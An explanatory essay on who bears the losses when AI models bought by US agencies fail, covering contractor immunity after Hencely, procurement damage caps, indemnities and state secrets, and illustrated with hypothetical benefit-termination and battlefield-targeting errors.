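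Boyle's third condition gives developers a reason to disclose bad test results, since a supplier that hides a known danger loses the defence. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic may discourage frank warnings.

According to Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), a contractor's protection after Hencely depends on what the government required or authorized, and no longer on whether the work took place in a war zone. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expects defense companies to reconsider their prices and the risks they take. Higher prices would cost taxpayers money, but when the government and the contractor are both immune, the injured person bears the whole loss and the company that could correct the fault has less reason to do so. This argument is especially strong for a general model, because one correction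 can benefit thousands of customers.

### What the contract lets the government recover

An agency can sue its prime contractor for breach of contract. But under the government's standard terms for commercial products and services, it cannot recover consequential damages caused by defects in items it has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Consequential damages are losses that follow from the defect, such as the cost of correcting thousands of decisions. The agency may still recover direct losses, such as the price it paid or the extra cost of a replacement.

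An agency could negotiate a warranty that covers such losses, but a company would want to be paid for the risk. If there were a 1% chance each year of a failure that cost $1.5 million to correct, the expected cost would be $15,000 a year, which a supplier could not cover from a $1 contract.

For very dangerous work, the government may take over the contractor's risk. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the Pentagon and some other agencies promise to cover losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks that insurance does not pay for. If a victim then won a case against the contractor, taxpayers would pay. Agencies grant these indemnities individually, and no published agreement shows that a frontier developer has one. An indemnity might cover a model that helps run a nuclear weapons laboratory, but almost certainly not an office chatbot.

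The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies whose anti-terrorism products the Department of Homeland Security has approved. An AI tool that screens cargo for explosives could be eligible. The department reviews evidence that a product works before approving it, so the law in effect offers companies limited liability for passing an evaluation.

### Benefits stopped for 10,000 people

Suppose a federal agency buys an AI agent for $1 from a reseller under a OneGov deal and uses it to check whether people still qualify for a monthly benefit. The agent misreads their records and wrongly stops payments to 10,000 people, who each lose $1,200 before anyone notices, or $12 million in total. The recipients also pay an average of $300 each in late fees and interest on borrowed money, or $3 million in total, and the agency spends $150 per case, or $1.5 million, correcting the errors.

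Each recipient can appeal to the agency and, if necessary, to a court. This is the easiest claim to win, because the law already entitles the recipients to the money. If the agency accepts the mistake, it will probably repay everyone without a lawsuit. The $12 million is then not a new loss, since the government already owed it.

The recipients will find it much harder to recover the $3 million. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky*, another 1988 case, officials had wrongly ended people's disability benefits. Those people later received the missing payments, but they also sought damages from the officials for what they suffered while they waited. The Supreme Court refused to let them sue for this. A suit under the Federal Tort Claims Act would face the Act's exception for policy judgments and its requirement that a private person would be liable for similar conduct. Social Security law also largely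 confines claimants to its own appeals process. A recipient who lost an apartment would therefore probably get the $1,200 back and nothing for the eviction.

A recipient could try suing the developer instead. The contractor defence should not block this claim, because the agency asked for correct decisions and did not specify the error. But the recipient has no contract with the developer, and many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. The developer would also blame the agency for letting an AI agent stop payments without human review. A recipient who had a stroke after losing the money for medicine would have a stronger case, because the rule on financial losses does not cover physical injury. They would still have to prove that losing the money caused the stroke.

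The agency's own claim, for the $1.5 million it spent on corrections, would be against the reseller. The standard terms treat most of that spending as consequential damage, so the agency could probably recover little more than the $1 it paid. GSA's clause on decommissioning costs would add 25 cents if the cap refers to the contract's price. The reseller might then claim against the developer, but commercial agreements commonly limit a supplier's liability to roughly what the customer has paid.

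The failure has created $4.5 million in new losses. Recipients bear $3 million, taxpayers bear almost all of the other $1.5 million, and the companies bear at most a few dollars plus their legal fees. The companies could owe more if there was fraud. If the reseller had knowingly submitted false test scores to win the contract, the government could sue under the False Claims Act, which provides for triple damages and a penalty of thousands of dollars for each false claim, but an honest developer with a bad product would not face this liability.

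One can reasonably argue that the agency should bear most of the loss, because it decided what the agent could do, knew how much the payments mattered, and could have required a person to check each decision. But the developer is better placed to fix the model, and this contract gives it no direct financial reason to do so, though it may still want to protect its reputation and win the next contract.

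### The same kind of error on a battlefield

Suppose an integrator builds a general model into a military targeting tool. The tool summarizes a file on a warehouse abroad and leaves out a recent note that families are sheltering there. An officer approves a strike that kills 30 civilians.

The families could not expect to win damages from the US government, because the exceptions for combat and for foreign countries both apply. The Pentagon sometimes makes condolence payments, but it chooses whether to pay and how much. If the strike had hit American soldiers, the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* would have barred their claims over injuries connected with their service, though they would have had access to military medical care and benefits.

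A suit against the integrator or the developer is more likely to succeed than it was before Hencely. The military ordered a summary but did not order or authorize the omission, so the companies could no longer defeat the claim just by pointing out that it arose in combat. They would argue that the real cause was the officer's decision to strike. Hencely still allows that argument, because a court can treat a claim as preempted if it attacks a military decision.

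The outcome would depend partly on what the officer could see. If the tool showed the original note beside its summary and the officer ignored it, the military would seem mostly at fault. If the tool hid the source, or if the integrator had promised that the tool would flag signs of civilians, the families would have a better case against the integrator. Palantir's contracts reportedly make the government responsible for the data. That would help Palantir if the note was missing from the data, but much less if its software had dropped the note.

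The Pentagon would be unlikely to recover much from either company. It has mostly used other transaction agreements with frontier developers, so the standard terms' limit on consequential damages does not apply unless the parties adopted something like it. The negotiated liability terms are mostly secret. The Pentagon might not want to sue anyway, because it would have to describe its own mistake in court.

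### What secrecy prevents

The government can refuse to produce evidence in a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognized this state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court did not make it hand the report over. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures, and critics said it contained few real secrets.

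Secrecy can hurt a developer as well as a victim. If the families sued Anthropic over Claude Gov, the company would need the prompts, which only the government side would have, to show that its model had received bad data. A court might decide that Anthropic could not defend itself fairly without them and dismiss the case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute about a cancelled stealth aircraft, secrecy prevented a court from judging the contractors' main defence. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. If the Pentagon had already paid for a faulty model, the same approach could let the supplier keep the money.

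Liability also does not guarantee an explanation. A developer with an indemnity could settle with the families at public expense without admitting anything or releasing any documents. A court can sometimes let lawyers with security clearances see the evidence, but the public still would not learn what went wrong. In Australia, by contrast, OpenAI publicly explained much of the Medicare breach before anyone had established that it owed money.

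Congress can demand an explanation without waiting for a lawsuit. In October, officials planned to withhold the Minab report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although people involved said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since. A provision in the House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not begin as long as the Pentagon maintains, as it did in October, that the investigation is still going on.
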